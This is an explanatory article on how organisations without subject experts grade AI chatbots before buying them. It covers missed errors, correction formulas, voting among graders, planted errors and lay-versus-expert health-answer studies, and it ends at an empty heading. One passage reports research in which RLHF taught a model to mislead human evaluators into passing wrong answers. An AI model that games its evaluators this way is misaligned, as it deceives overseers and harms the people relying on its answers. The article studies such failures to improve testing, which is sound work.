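# Acceptance testing of AI systems by organisations without domain expertise

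## What an acceptance test is and how it can pass a faulty system

An acceptance test is a check a buyer makes before approving, paying for or deploying a system. The practice is older than AI. CWDS's *Validation / Acceptance Test*, an entry in a California government glossary, describes formal testing against users' needs that lets the users, or another authorised body, decide whether to accept a system. Hospitals, government agencies and law offices now face the same decision about systems that answer questions and draft documents in ordinary prose. Some of them grade the answers themselves, without help from a doctor or lawyer. The question is how often such a buyer passes answers that an expert would reject, and how far that distorts its estimate of the system's accuracy.

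Suppose a city office wants to buy a chatbot that answers residents' questions about housing and childcare benefits. It picks 100 questions from last year's enquiries as test cases and runs the chatbot on them. A grader, who may be a person or a program, marks each answer right or wrong. The score here is the number of answers marked right, and the office set a passing threshold of 85 before the test. The chatbot scores 90, so the office signs the contract.

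FINOS's *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance for financial institutions, sets out much the same steps, ending with a formal sign-off. It also explains that a threshold is needed because, although the goal for ordinary software is often a 100% pass rate, a lower rate is likely to be acceptable for applications built on language models. A buyer who has agreed to accept 15 wrong answers in 100 cannot reject a product because of one visible error, as a buyer who expects perfection could, and so depends on counting the wrong answers correctly.

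Counting them requires knowledge of the benefits rules. The Australian Government's *Statement 26*, part of its technical standard for AI, describes a test criterion as a comparison of the actual output with an expected output, so somebody has to know what to expect. The grader may have that knowledge, or it may be written down in a reference answer (a stored correct answer) or a rubric (a list of criteria to check one by one). The knowledge is still needed if the grader is an AI grader, a language model that judges another system's answers.

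Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject the system answers questions about, such as medicine, law or, in the city's case, the benefits rules. Technical expertise is knowledge of how AI systems work. The two are easily confused because buyers use one phrase for both. Officials at five US agencies told the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that they lacked "subject matter experts" for buying AI, and gave data scientists and software engineers as examples (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). A data scientist can tell the city whether 100 questions are enough, but the city needs someone who knows the benefits rules to say whether a lodger's rent counts as household income.

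Involving users does not guarantee that a subject expert checks the system either. FINOS wants end users, or representatives who understand the business processes, to run the cases and validate the results. The Australian Government requires user acceptance testing with "a diversity of end users", but that criterion does not mention subject experts. A hospital doctor who uses a system is also an expert in its subject, but a local resident or a new member of the call-centre staff is not.

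### Counting the errors a grader misses

Now suppose a benefits specialist regrades the city's 100 answers, and take the specialist's verdict as the truth.

| | Grader marks it right | Grader marks it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, by the specialist's judgement | 76 | 4 (false fails) | 80 |
| Wrong, by the specialist's judgement | 14 (false passes) | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

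Measured accuracy is the share of answers the grader marks as right, which is 90% here. True accuracy, written *a*, is the share that are right by the best available expert judgement, though experts also err and disagree. It is 80% here. A false pass is a wrong answer marked right, and a false fail is a right answer marked wrong. The test had 14 false passes and only 4 false fails, so the office bought a chatbot whose true accuracy is below the office's threshold of 85.

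The grader passed 14 of the 20 wrong answers, so its false-pass rate, *m*, is 70%. It failed 4 of the 80 correct answers, so its false-fail rate, *f*, is 5%. Of the 90 answers that passed, the same 14 were wrong, which is about 16%. Both the 70% and the 16% correctly describe the same grading, so a salesman could quote the lower figure and a critic the higher one.

The false-pass rate describes the grader, but the share of passed answers that are wrong also depends on the chatbot. Suppose the same grader, with the same *m* and *f*, marks a worse chatbot that gets 40 of the 100 questions wrong. The grader still passes 70% of the wrong answers, which is now 28, along with 57 of the 60 right ones. Of the 85 answers that pass, 33% are wrong.

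Overall agreement with an expert can mislead in the same way. The city's grader agrees with the specialist on 82 of the 100 answers but misses most of the errors. Agreement is high because most of the answers are right, and those are easy to agree on. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification*, guidance for British police forces that test AI tools, warns forces not to judge tools that classify or predict by their accuracy when the thing they are looking for is rare and missing it has serious consequences. The same warning applies to a grader looking for wrong answers.

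### Three ways a faulty system gets accepted

A system is faulty, as the term is used here, if the buyer would have rejected it after learning of its errors and weighing them properly. Missed errors are only one reason a faulty system can pass an acceptance test.

The grader may not see the error. For example, if the chatbot quotes last year's income limit, a clerk who does not know that the limit has changed will pass the answer.

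A faulty system can also pass when the grader sees its errors, if the scoring rule gives them too little weight. Suppose the clerk marks every wrong income limit as wrong, but correctness makes up only a tenth of the total score. The system can still pass because of its low price and pleasant interface. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the Auditor General of Ontario examined a purchase of medical note-taking software in which accuracy counted for 4% of the score, with no minimum. A plain count of right answers can cause the same problem on a smaller scale, since it gives equal weight to a wrong office address and a wrong eviction deadline.

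A faulty system can also pass because the test never triggers the error. For example, the chatbot may mishandle shared custody when none of the 100 questions mentions it. Even if one does, the error may not appear, because the same input can produce different outputs, as the Australian Government's *Evaluate* points out. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good. The Australian standard suggests repeating test cases for this reason, but acknowledges that full coverage may not be viable. US federal guidance, as the GAO summarises it, says that test data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as close as possible to the data in real use.

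Distinguishing these cases matters in practice because their remedies differ. Using a benefits specialist as the grader would lower the false-pass rate, but it would not change a scoring rule that ignores the marks or add the missing question about custody.

### Why fluent answers are hard to grade

A grader who does not know the subject has to mark an answer on its visible features, such as whether it addresses the question and whether it is clear, detailed, confident and sourced. In a colleague's memo, these are reasonable signs of knowledge, since someone who writes clearly about housing law has probably read some. A language model can produce all of them whether or not its answer is right.

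In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 737 free-text legal questions to 15 models. Software scored the 11,055 answers separately for relevancy to the question and for correctness against an expert-validated reference answer. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation was low partly because nearly all the answers scored high on relevancy, and a score that hardly varies cannot correlate strongly with anything. Similarly, if almost every answer looks responsive, a grader cannot use that quality to tell good answers from bad ones. The study did not measure how lay readers would have judged the answers.

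Length is a slightly better sign. In the same data, longer answers tended to be more correct, but only weakly (0.21), and partly because the scoring method gives credit for additional correct content. Lay readers seem to rely on length more than this weak relationship justifies. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants recruited online estimated the chance that a model's answer was right, while the experimenters varied the length of the explanation, from a median of 34 words to 115 in one condition. Longer explanations made readers more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The models in that experiment are long out of date, but there is less reason to think that readers now judge answers differently.

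The evidence on whether readers notice bad citations is more mixed. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' choices between answers from models with web search. Citations that supported the claim made users favour an answer (a coefficient of 0.29), and irrelevant citations did so almost as much (0.27). In *SciArena* (2025), which used questions about scientific literature, supporting citations helped an answer and irrelevant ones counted against it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that a single citation raised trust as much as five did, but random citations lowered it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that people judging scientific answers preferred fewer citations, from more varied sources. Readers therefore notice some bad citations in some settings, but a buyer cannot assume that its own staff will.

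The bad citations that matter most may also be the least conspicuous. Among 5,140 legal citations that Manrique and colleagues had an AI grader classify, 53.2% were correct and 1.6% referred to a law that does not exist. The remaining 45.2% named a real law that did not support the claim. A conscientious layperson who looked up each citation to see whether it existed would catch about one bad citation in thirty. (A human team checked a sample of answers and agreed with the AI grader's flag for wrong or invented citations in 91% of cases. The models answered from memory, so a product connected to a legal database may well do better.)

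Training can make the problem worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of, whether or not they are correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators misjudged 42.9% of a model's question-answering outputs before RLHF and 58.5% after it. Those figures include both false passes and false fails, but the false-pass rate alone also rose substantially. The effect is not inevitable, since a model trained with a more accurate reward signal misled evaluators far less often.

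Asking graders to score correctness separately from style helps less than one would hope. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators given separate criteria still blurred correctness, relevance and consistency together. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. The study describes how people grade but gives no false-pass rate. Still, it suggests that the city's clerk is most likely to be misled on the long question involving three interacting rules, where a mistake is also most likely to cost a resident money. Some official advice invites the same confusion. The College of Policing lists fluency and coherence, which current chatbots achieve nearly every time, among the qualities to measure in generative tools, alongside whether the output matches its source.

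An omission is harder to notice than a false statement, including a hallucination (content the system states as fact that is invented or unsupported by its source), because it leaves no text for someone to question. For example, a resident asks a chatbot whether she qualifies for childcare support. The chatbot accurately explains the income limit, the age limit and the form, but leaves out that she must apply within 30 days. A clerk can verify every sentence and find nothing wrong. To notice the omission, the clerk must already know about the deadline or have a rubric written by someone who did.

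### What different kinds of evidence can show

The city would like to know *m* for its own graders on its chatbot's answers. It can calculate a corrected accuracy from *m* and *f*, but it must first measure or estimate both, and most of the evidence concerns other people's graders.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which laypeople and experts judge the same answers. These yield a false-pass rate directly if the laypeople judge each answer right or wrong. Many collect ratings instead. In MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants evaluated medical answers written by doctors or generated by a model, and physicians labelled the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. Ratings can show whether readers tell good advice from bad, but not which answers a buyer would have accepted. The experimenters also choose how many wrong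 answers to include, which largely determines the share of passed answers that are wrong, so that share does not carry over to a real purchase. Researchers sometimes forbid participants to look anything up, whereas a clerk can consult the rule book. Preference studies, such as *Search Arena*, show what influences a reader's choice, but not whether the chosen answer was right.

A re-audit is a second, more expert or more thorough grading of answers or reference answers. It examines errors that slipped through an actual evaluation, which a laboratory study cannot fully reproduce. What it can measure depends on which answers the second grader checks. If the specialist had rechecked only the 90 answers the city passed, the specialist would have found 14 wrong but could not have calculated the 70% miss rate, which also requires the 6 wrong answers the clerk caught. The original graders in a re-audit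 may also have been researchers or clinicians, in which case their misses are weak evidence of what a city clerk would miss.

Surveys can show how many buyers test at all and whom they ask to grade the answers, but respondents cannot report errors that nobody noticed. Government auditors examine real purchases, using the scoring sheets and test cases on file. They can find an error that a grader recorded but that other results outweighed under the scoring rule, or see that the test had very few cases. But they will miss any error the grader missed, unless they have an expert grade the answers again.

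## How missed errors raise the measured accuracy

The answers that pass a test are a mixture of right answers and wrong answers that slipped through. Right answers make up a share *a* of the total, and the grader passes all of them except the share *f*. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − *a*, and the grader passes the share *m* of those. So:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*m*

For the city's chatbot, with *a* = 0.80, *f* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.70, this gives 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90, the score the office saw.

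Suppose the office raises its threshold to 90% and gives the grading to a more careful clerk, with *m* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.02. The same chatbot now has a measured accuracy of 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.904, so it passes again. Of the answers the clerk passed, 0.120 / 0.904, or 13.3%, are wrong. The office thinks it has bought a chatbot that gets fewer than one question in ten wrong, but the chatbot gets one in five wrong.

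False fails lower the score, so measured accuracy can also be too low. It is too high whenever *a* is below *m* / (*m* + *f*). For this clerk that threshold is 96.8%, so the clerk would overstate the accuracy of almost any chatbot the city is likely to be offered. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to AI graders. In its example, the grader passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, which puts the threshold at 75%. That grader would understate the accuracy of a system that is right 90% of the time.

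The formula can also be written as *m* + *a*(1 − *f* − *m*), which for this clerk is 0.60 + 0.38*a*. A chatbot that got every question wrong would still score 60%, and raising true accuracy by 10 points adds only 3.8 points to the score. A rival vendor's chatbot that was right 90% of the time would score 94.2%, against 90.4% for the first. The office might reasonably choose between them on price, without knowing that the first makes twice as many mistakes.

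### Working back to the true accuracy

If the office knows *m* and *f*, it can solve the formula for *a*:

*a* = (measured accuracy − *m*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

Here that is (0.904 − 0.60) / 0.38 = 0.80. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a negative result for 96.9% of uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably false. But its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty arises because the 96.9% figure came from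 only 32 uninfected people.

The correction is undefined when *f* + *m* = 1, because the denominator is zero. A grader with these error rates is as likely to pass a wrong answer as a right one, so the score would be the same whatever the true accuracy. When *f* + *m* is close to 1, the formula still returns a number, but a small error in *m* or *f* produces a large error in *a*.

The correction can also return impossible values. If the grader does better than chance, the measured accuracy should lie between *m* and 1 − *f*, apart from sampling error. If it falls outside that range, the assumed error rates are wrong or the samples were too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an AI grader that checked recommended titles against a catalogue. For one film catalogue, one of the grader's error rates was estimated from three labelled examples,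 and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

By the same bounds, a score of 90.4% means that *f* is at most about 10%, but *m* could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. A high score therefore limits how many right answers the office's clerk can have failed, but it puts almost no limit on how many wrong ones the clerk missed.

When a grader finds no errors, the measured accuracy is 100%, and the formula returns 100% or more whatever the value of *m*. It therefore cannot correct for the errors the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents in which the AI grader flagged no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

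The hardest condition to meet in a purchase is that the grader's error rates must be measured on answers like the ones in the test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. An AI grader saw a model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, and judged whether it led to the right answer. In biology, the grader marked about 1% of one model's right answers as wrong, but 25% of another's. When Fiedler used the grader's error rates on the first model to correct the second model's score, the score fell from 70% to 24%, although the second model's true accuracy was 77%.

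In law, the problem was the grader itself, which passed roughly 72% of one model's wrong answers and scored that model at 72% when its true accuracy was 33%. Even with error rates measured on the same model, the corrected estimate was 2%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 38%. The models that answered the questions were small, and a stronger grader would miss fewer errors. But any grader, including a human, would have the same problem if its *f* + *m* were close to 1.

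Another method worked better. It starts with the accuracy measured on a sample with known labels, then adjusts that figure using the grader's marks on the rest. It gives the marks less weight when they match the labels less closely. In the law example, this method gave 37%. With a grader this poor, the result is mostly what the labelled sample alone would have given.

### Why a larger test does not help

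Asking more questions reduces the effect of chance on the result, but the clerk still misses 60% of the wrong answers. The table shows the chance that a chatbot reaches the 90% threshold when the clerk grades it and when a specialist with *m* = 0.05 does. Both graders wrongly fail 2% of right answers, and the calculation treats each answer as independent.

| True accuracy | Clerk, 100 answers | Clerk, 1,000 answers | Specialist, 100 answers | Specialist, 1,000 answers |
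|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | over 99% | over 99% | 93% | over 99% |
| 80% | 64% | 69% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 20% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The larger test slightly raises the chance of passing for the chatbot with a true accuracy of 80%, because its expected score with the clerk is 90.4%, just above the threshold. With 10,000 questions the chance would be about 91%. The larger test does stop the 70% chatbot from passing, since its expected score is 86.6%. The clerk's marking in effect lowers the threshold from 90% to a true accuracy of about 79%, and a larger test only makes the results follow that lower threshold more reliably.

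It also makes the office more confident in the wrong number. With 1,000 answers and a score of 90.4%, the usual 95% interval runs from about 89% to 92%, well above 80%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 test answers, such intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few values where the grader's two kinds of error cancelled out.

Factories faced this problem long before AI systems existed. In acceptance sampling, an inspector examines a fixed number of items from a lot, and the buyer accepts the whole lot if no more than a certain number are defective. The city's test has the same form, with 100 items and at most 10 defects. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a doctoral dissertation, criticised the traditional calculations for assuming perfect inspection despite considerable evidence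 to the contrary, and showed how both kinds of inspection error change the chance of accepting a lot.

*Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) gives the standard formula for the "apparent" defect rate, which counts both the defects the inspector catches and the good items the inspector wrongly rejects. In the notation used here, the formula is (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*) + *af*. For the clerk this is 0.096, which equals 1 minus the measured accuracy. Inspection errors flatten the curve that relates a lot's quality to its chance of acceptance, so the buyer accepts more bad lots and rejects more good ones.

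A buyer who knew *m* and *f* could raise the pass mark to compensate. With this clerk grading, the office would have to set the pass mark at 94.2% to require a true accuracy of 90%. It would also need more questions, because the clerk's grades distinguish only weakly between good and bad chatbots. Under Edwards and colleagues' variance formula, the clerk would have to grade about three times as many answers as the specialist to estimate the 80% chatbot's accuracy as precisely, even if the office knew both error rates exactly.

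In practice the organisation won't know its checker's error rates exactly, and they may change. Menzefricke extended the sampling calculation to inspectors whose error rates vary from one lot to the next, and found that this changes both the acceptance curve and the sample size a buyer needs. The error rates of a clerk who knows housing rules well and childcare rules badly will also vary, depending on the topic. A pass mark adjusted using last year's housing questions would be too low for a test about childcare.

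### What voting does

Another response is to use three clerks and take the majority verdict. A wrong answer then passes if at least two of them miss the error. If each clerk misses errors independently with probability *m*, the wrong answer passes with probability *m*³ + 3*m*²(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.30, the majority passes 21.6% of wrong answers, which is better than one clerk. With *m* = 0.60, it passes 64.8%, which is worse than one clerk. It also fails almost no right answers, so the chatbot's measured accuracy rises from 90.4% with one clerk to 92.9%. A majority of five such clerks would pass 68.3% of the wrong answers. These results follow from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Adding independent voters makes the majority more reliable if each voter is usually right, and less reliable if each is usually wrong. The clerk with *m* = 0.60 marks about 86% of all answers correctly, but misjudges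 most of the wrong ones.

A stricter rule would pass an answer only if all three clerks pass it. With *m* = 0.60 and independent errors, that cuts the false-pass rate to 21.6% and raises the false-fail rate to about 6%. Maisano and colleagues recommend majority voting instead, because requiring unanimity rejected far too many good lots in their examples. But those examples included inspectors who wrongly rejected up to 60% of good items. When graders seldom fail a right answer and often pass a wrong one, requiring unanimity rejects fewer right answers and catches more wrong ones.

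All of these figures assume that one clerk's mistake makes it no more or less likely that the next clerk will make it too. Suppose that all three learned the rules from the same leaflet, which omits the 30-day deadline for childcare support. When the chatbot omits the deadline as well, all three will pass the answer, even if they have never spoken to each other. If every error they miss is of this kind, the three clerks catch the same 40% of wrong answers, and both voting rules pass the other 60%.

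Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the latest common cause of the jurors' votes to be the truth about whether the defendant is guilty. In a courtroom, the jurors usually also share a body of evidence, and if it misleads one of them, it is likely to mislead the others. Similarly, graders without domain expertise read the same fluent answer and lack the same knowledge, so an error that one grader misses is likely to be missed by the others.

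A study of AI graders shows how large the effect can be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The study counted the majority label from 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

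The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the effective number of independent graders is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of graders and *r* is the average correlation. Nine graders were therefore equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. As *k* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so adding more similar models could not have raised it above about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI graders were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. Even when all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the pairs.

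The same mechanism applies to three clerks in a benefits office, but the numbers do not carry over, because these experiments measured agreement among language models on a task that needs no specialist knowledge. The city would gain more by adding one colleague who knows the rules than by adding several who don't. If a specialist with *m* = 0.05 can veto any answer, at most 5% of wrong answers pass, however much the clerks' mistakes overlap.

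### Estimating the false-pass rate with planted errors

The office can estimate *m* inexpensively by planting answers known to be wrong. A specialist writes or checks 40 such answers, the office mixes them with the ordinary test answers, and the clerk grades them all without knowing which were planted. If the clerk passes 24 of the 40, the estimate of *m* is 0.60, with a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.74.

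With a measured accuracy of 90.4% and *f* = 0.02, the chatbot's implied true accuracy ranges across that interval from 86% (*m* = 0.45) to 68% (*m* = 0.74). Forty planted errors are enough to show that the clerk misses many errors, but too few to give a useful estimate of the chatbot's accuracy.

The office needs *f* as well, even though it is small. If *f* were 0.05 instead of 0.02, the same score would imply a true accuracy of 87% instead of 80%. The office should therefore include answers it knows are right. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the best split for this clerk as slightly more known right answers than known wrong ones.

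Planting works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Easier ones overstate the grader's ability to catch errors. Suppose the chatbot's real errors are omitted deadlines and misapplied exceptions, but the specialist creates errors by changing a digit in an income limit. The clerk has a sheet listing the limits, which doesn't help with the real errors, and passes only 30% of the planted ones. The office would put *m* = 0.30 into the formula and estimate the true accuracy at 89%, when the chatbot is right only 80% of the time.

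Errors that the clerk caught in earlier tests are also poor choices for planting, because the clerk can already catch them. Wrong answers that a specialist found in AI output are better. They should come from the product under test, because error rates in Fiedler's experiment differed greatly between two models answering the same questions.

The number of plants can also change the grader's behaviour. Jiang, Srinivasan and colleagues note in *Modeling errors in sampling inspection* that inspectors' accuracy depends on the defect rate, the time available and the complexity of the task, among other things. A clerk who has already found ten absurd answers will read the eleventh more suspiciously than usual. The office can reduce this problem by spreading the plants over a large batch and giving the clerk no more time than in an ordinary test.

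### Having an expert regrade a sample

The other way is to have a specialist regrade a random sample of the answers the clerk passed. This uses the chatbot's real errors, so nobody has to guess what they look like. It estimates the share of passed answers that are wrong (13.3% in the running example), not *m* itself.

A small sample can be enough to detect a bad grader. With 13.3% of the passed answers wrong, a specialist who spends an afternoon regrading 60 of them should find about eight errors, which could have stopped this purchase. The chance of finding none is about 1 in 5,000.

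A sample with no errors is weaker evidence than it looks. If the specialist finds no errors in 60 passed answers, up to about 5% of all the passed answers could still be wrong, at 95% confidence (the rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the sample size). Suppose the clerk graded 1,000 answers and passed 904, and the specialist confirms 80 of the 96 fails as errors. Up to 45 errors could remain among the passed answers, so *m* could be as high as 45 / (80 + 45), or 36%. That would be tolerable for this chatbot, which would still be right at least 87% of the time, but the same clerk would be a bad choice for grading a less accurate one.

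Estimating *m* requires checking the failed answers too, or a random sample of them. It also helps because a specialist who receives only passed answers knows what the clerk decided and may be inclined to agree. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges a similar weakness in its own labelling, where the form showed the human labeller the AI grader's verdict. The office should mix passed and failed answers and hide the clerk's marks.

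If the specialist can grade a random sample of all the answers, the office may not need the clerk's error rates, because the share that the specialist marks right is a direct estimate of *a*. Lee and colleagues compared this with using the same number of human labels to correct an AI grader's score. The correction was not more precise for any of the seven AI graders they tested on a set of human preference votes. For the city's clerk, the correction would need about twice as many expert-checked answers as direct grading, even if the clerk marked an unlimited number of chatbot answers. Planted errors are more useful when the office expects to use the same graders repeatedly or wants to know whether a cheaper grader is reliable enough.

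Regrading depends on the sample being random and the specialist being right. The second condition is less certain than it seems, even on questions where experts agree. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which examined the labelling of factual errors in medical answers, found that annotators on a first pass missed both major and minor errors that later reviewers confirmed. If the city's specialist reads quickly and misses half of the errors, up to about 10% of the passed answers could be wrong even when the specialist finds no errors in a sample of 60.

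## Experiments in which laypeople and experts judge the same answers

The city clerk's 60% false-pass rate is invented. Experiments with real graders have found rates from about 20% to almost 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers asked graders to do. Some researchers told graders to look for errors, while others asked whether an answer seemed trustworthy or whether they would act on it, and a person can trust an answer without checking it.

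### Health answers with deliberate errors

In *MedHalu*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave laypeople and medically trained graders the same health answers and asked both groups whether each was hallucinated or incorrect. They started with 2,077 questions that already had correct answers and had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write plausible but wrong answers. For example, it wrote that cold air and dairy products cause pneumonia. About three quarters of the answers in the collection contain an error.

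For the human test, the researchers drew 500 answers and split them into ten batches of 50. Three medically trained graders and three laypeople marked each batch, making 30 of each in total. They had two hours per batch, or 2.4 minutes per answer. They could look things up, and the trained graders mentioned checking sites such as the NHS's.

The questions came from three datasets. HealthQA has short questions that medical experts wrote from articles on a health website, and MedicationQA has short consumer questions about drugs. LiveQA has longer questions that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine. In one LiveQA question, an airport worker with shingles asks when it is safe to go back to work.

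The paper gives each group's accuracy and its macro recall, which is the average of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of right answers passed. If *h* is the share of answers that contain an error, then:

macro recall = 1 − (*m* + *f*) / 2

accuracy = 1 − *hm* − (1 − *h*)*f*

For laypeople on HealthQA, macro recall was 0.75 and accuracy was 0.67. If the sample had the same share of errors as the full set (75%), the two equations give *m* = 0.41 and *f* = 0.09. The table shows the same calculation for the other results.

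| Question set | Graders | Accuracy | Wrong answers passed (*m*) | Right answers failed (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA | Laypeople | 67% | 41% | 9% |
| HealthQA | Medically trained | 81% | 22% | 10% |
| LiveQA | Laypeople | 51% | 53% | 39% |
| LiveQA | Medically trained | 59% | 40% | 44% |
| MedicationQA | Laypeople | 58% | 45% | 33% |
| MedicationQA | Medically trained | 73% | 27% | 27% |

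The last two columns are estimates. Rounding alone could move them by two or three points, and they do not match all the other figures in the paper. For example, they imply an average precision of 0.69 for the trained graders on MedicationQA, but the published value is 0.78.

On average, weighted by the size of the sets, laypeople passed about 44% of the wrong answers and trained graders passed about 26%. Both groups rejected about 20% of the right answers. Medical training therefore seems to have helped almost entirely by enabling graders to catch more errors, which is what experts are needed for in acceptance testing.

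Accuracy alone is a poor guide to these results because most of the answers were wrong. A grader who marked every answer as wrong without reading it would have scored about 75% on HealthQA, beating the laypeople, and 71% on LiveQA, beating the trained graders too.

Both groups had the most difficulty with LiveQA. The laypeople's two error rates add up to 0.92, close to 1, the value at which a grader's marks carry no information. These estimates are the least certain because the set is small (about 60 of the 500 answers, if the sample was proportional). But a resident's enquiry about benefits is probably more like a LiveQA question than a one-line question from HealthQA.

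#### What the errors and the experts were like

GPT-3.5 made these errors on request, so, like the specialist's planted errors, they may be easier or harder to spot than a chatbot's real ones. Some are hardly errors of fact. When asked what hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken eardrum, the model replied that the user should be careful because hydrogen peroxide can cause damage. The researchers count this as an error because it doesn't answer the question, but a layperson who accepted the reply had not believed anything false.

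The answer key may contain mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues report that the experts' labels matched the intended ones with an average kappa of 0.83 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Kappa cannot be higher than the plain rate of agreement, and the experts agreed with the key at most 81% of the time in the detection results, so the two figures cannot describe the same yes-or-no judgements. If GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote a correct answer when told to write a wrong one, some of the misses in the table are mistakes in the key.

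The paper breaks down detection by type of error only for language models. On HealthQA, GPT-4 was most accurate on answers that contradicted themselves (73%), followed by answers that contradicted known facts (67%) and answers that did not fit the question (63%). Laypeople might show the same pattern, since noticing that an answer contradicts itself takes no medical knowledge, but the study did not test this. The categories also overlap. The prompts for factual errors and for answers that did not fit the question used the same wrong answer as their example.

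The "experts" in this study needed at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine, but did not have to be practising doctors. Specialists might miss much less than 26%, so the gap between them and laypeople could be wider than the one in the table.

#### What these rates would do to a buyer's score

If lay judges made errors at the rates found in HealthQA, they would give the city's chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, a score of 81%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel at that accuracy. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time would score 88.5%, and one that was right half the time would score 66%. A difference of 45 points in true accuracy would therefore produce a difference of only about 22 points in the score.

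With the MedicationQA rates, even the 95% chatbot would score only 66%, and the office would reject every product it tried. Graders like these give good and bad systems similar scores.

The high false-fail rates may not apply when an organisation tests a system before buying it. The instructions warned graders about plausible but incorrect answers, and most of the answers they saw were wrong. A clerk testing a commercial chatbot sees mostly right answers and has less reason to be suspicious, so would probably fail fewer right answers and pass more wrong ones. However, the form gave graders some incentive to pass answers, since marking one wrong meant giving a reason, choosing a type of error and copying out the faulty text.

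### Health answers that readers call valid

Laypeople who were not told to look for errors passed nearly every answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. (The paper is the preprint of the study of 300 people that MIT Media Lab lists as a 2025 article in *NEJM AI*.) Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. Based on their combined scores, 56% of the answers were classed as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

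The researchers picked 30 AI answers from each group and 30 answers by HealthTap's doctors. In the main experiment, 96 participants each read ten of these without knowing who had written them.

| | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
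| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers rated the accurate AI answers about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the doctors' answers on both trust and completeness. The gap between accurate and inaccurate AI answers was about half as large and could be due to chance. Readers probably do notice some difference, however, because a further experiment with 100 new participants found a similar gap. In that experiment, 95% to 96% called the accurate answers valid, compared with 86% to 90% for the inaccurate ones.

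Participants in that experiment were also told that the answers had been written by a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The label made no measurable difference to how many people accepted the inaccurate answers. Of those who believed they were reading an AI's work, 88% called the inaccurate answers valid. A buyer's staff know they are testing an AI system, but on this evidence, knowing this does not make them much better at catching its errors.

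If every low-accuracy answer were wrong and "valid" meant a pass, *m* would be 0.87, *f* would be 0.05, and measured accuracy would be 0.87 + 0.08*a*. A chatbot with no accurate answers would score 87%, above the city's original threshold of 85%.

Neither assumption fully holds. An answer could be placed in the low group because three physicians said "maybe", meaning the information was debatable or depended on the patient's situation. A reader might also call an answer valid because it addressed the question. Both problems make the 87% higher than the true false-pass rate, though it is unclear by how much. Along with the different instructions, they may also explain part of the gap between the 87% and *MedHalu*'s 44%.

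#### What the physicians did when they knew the source

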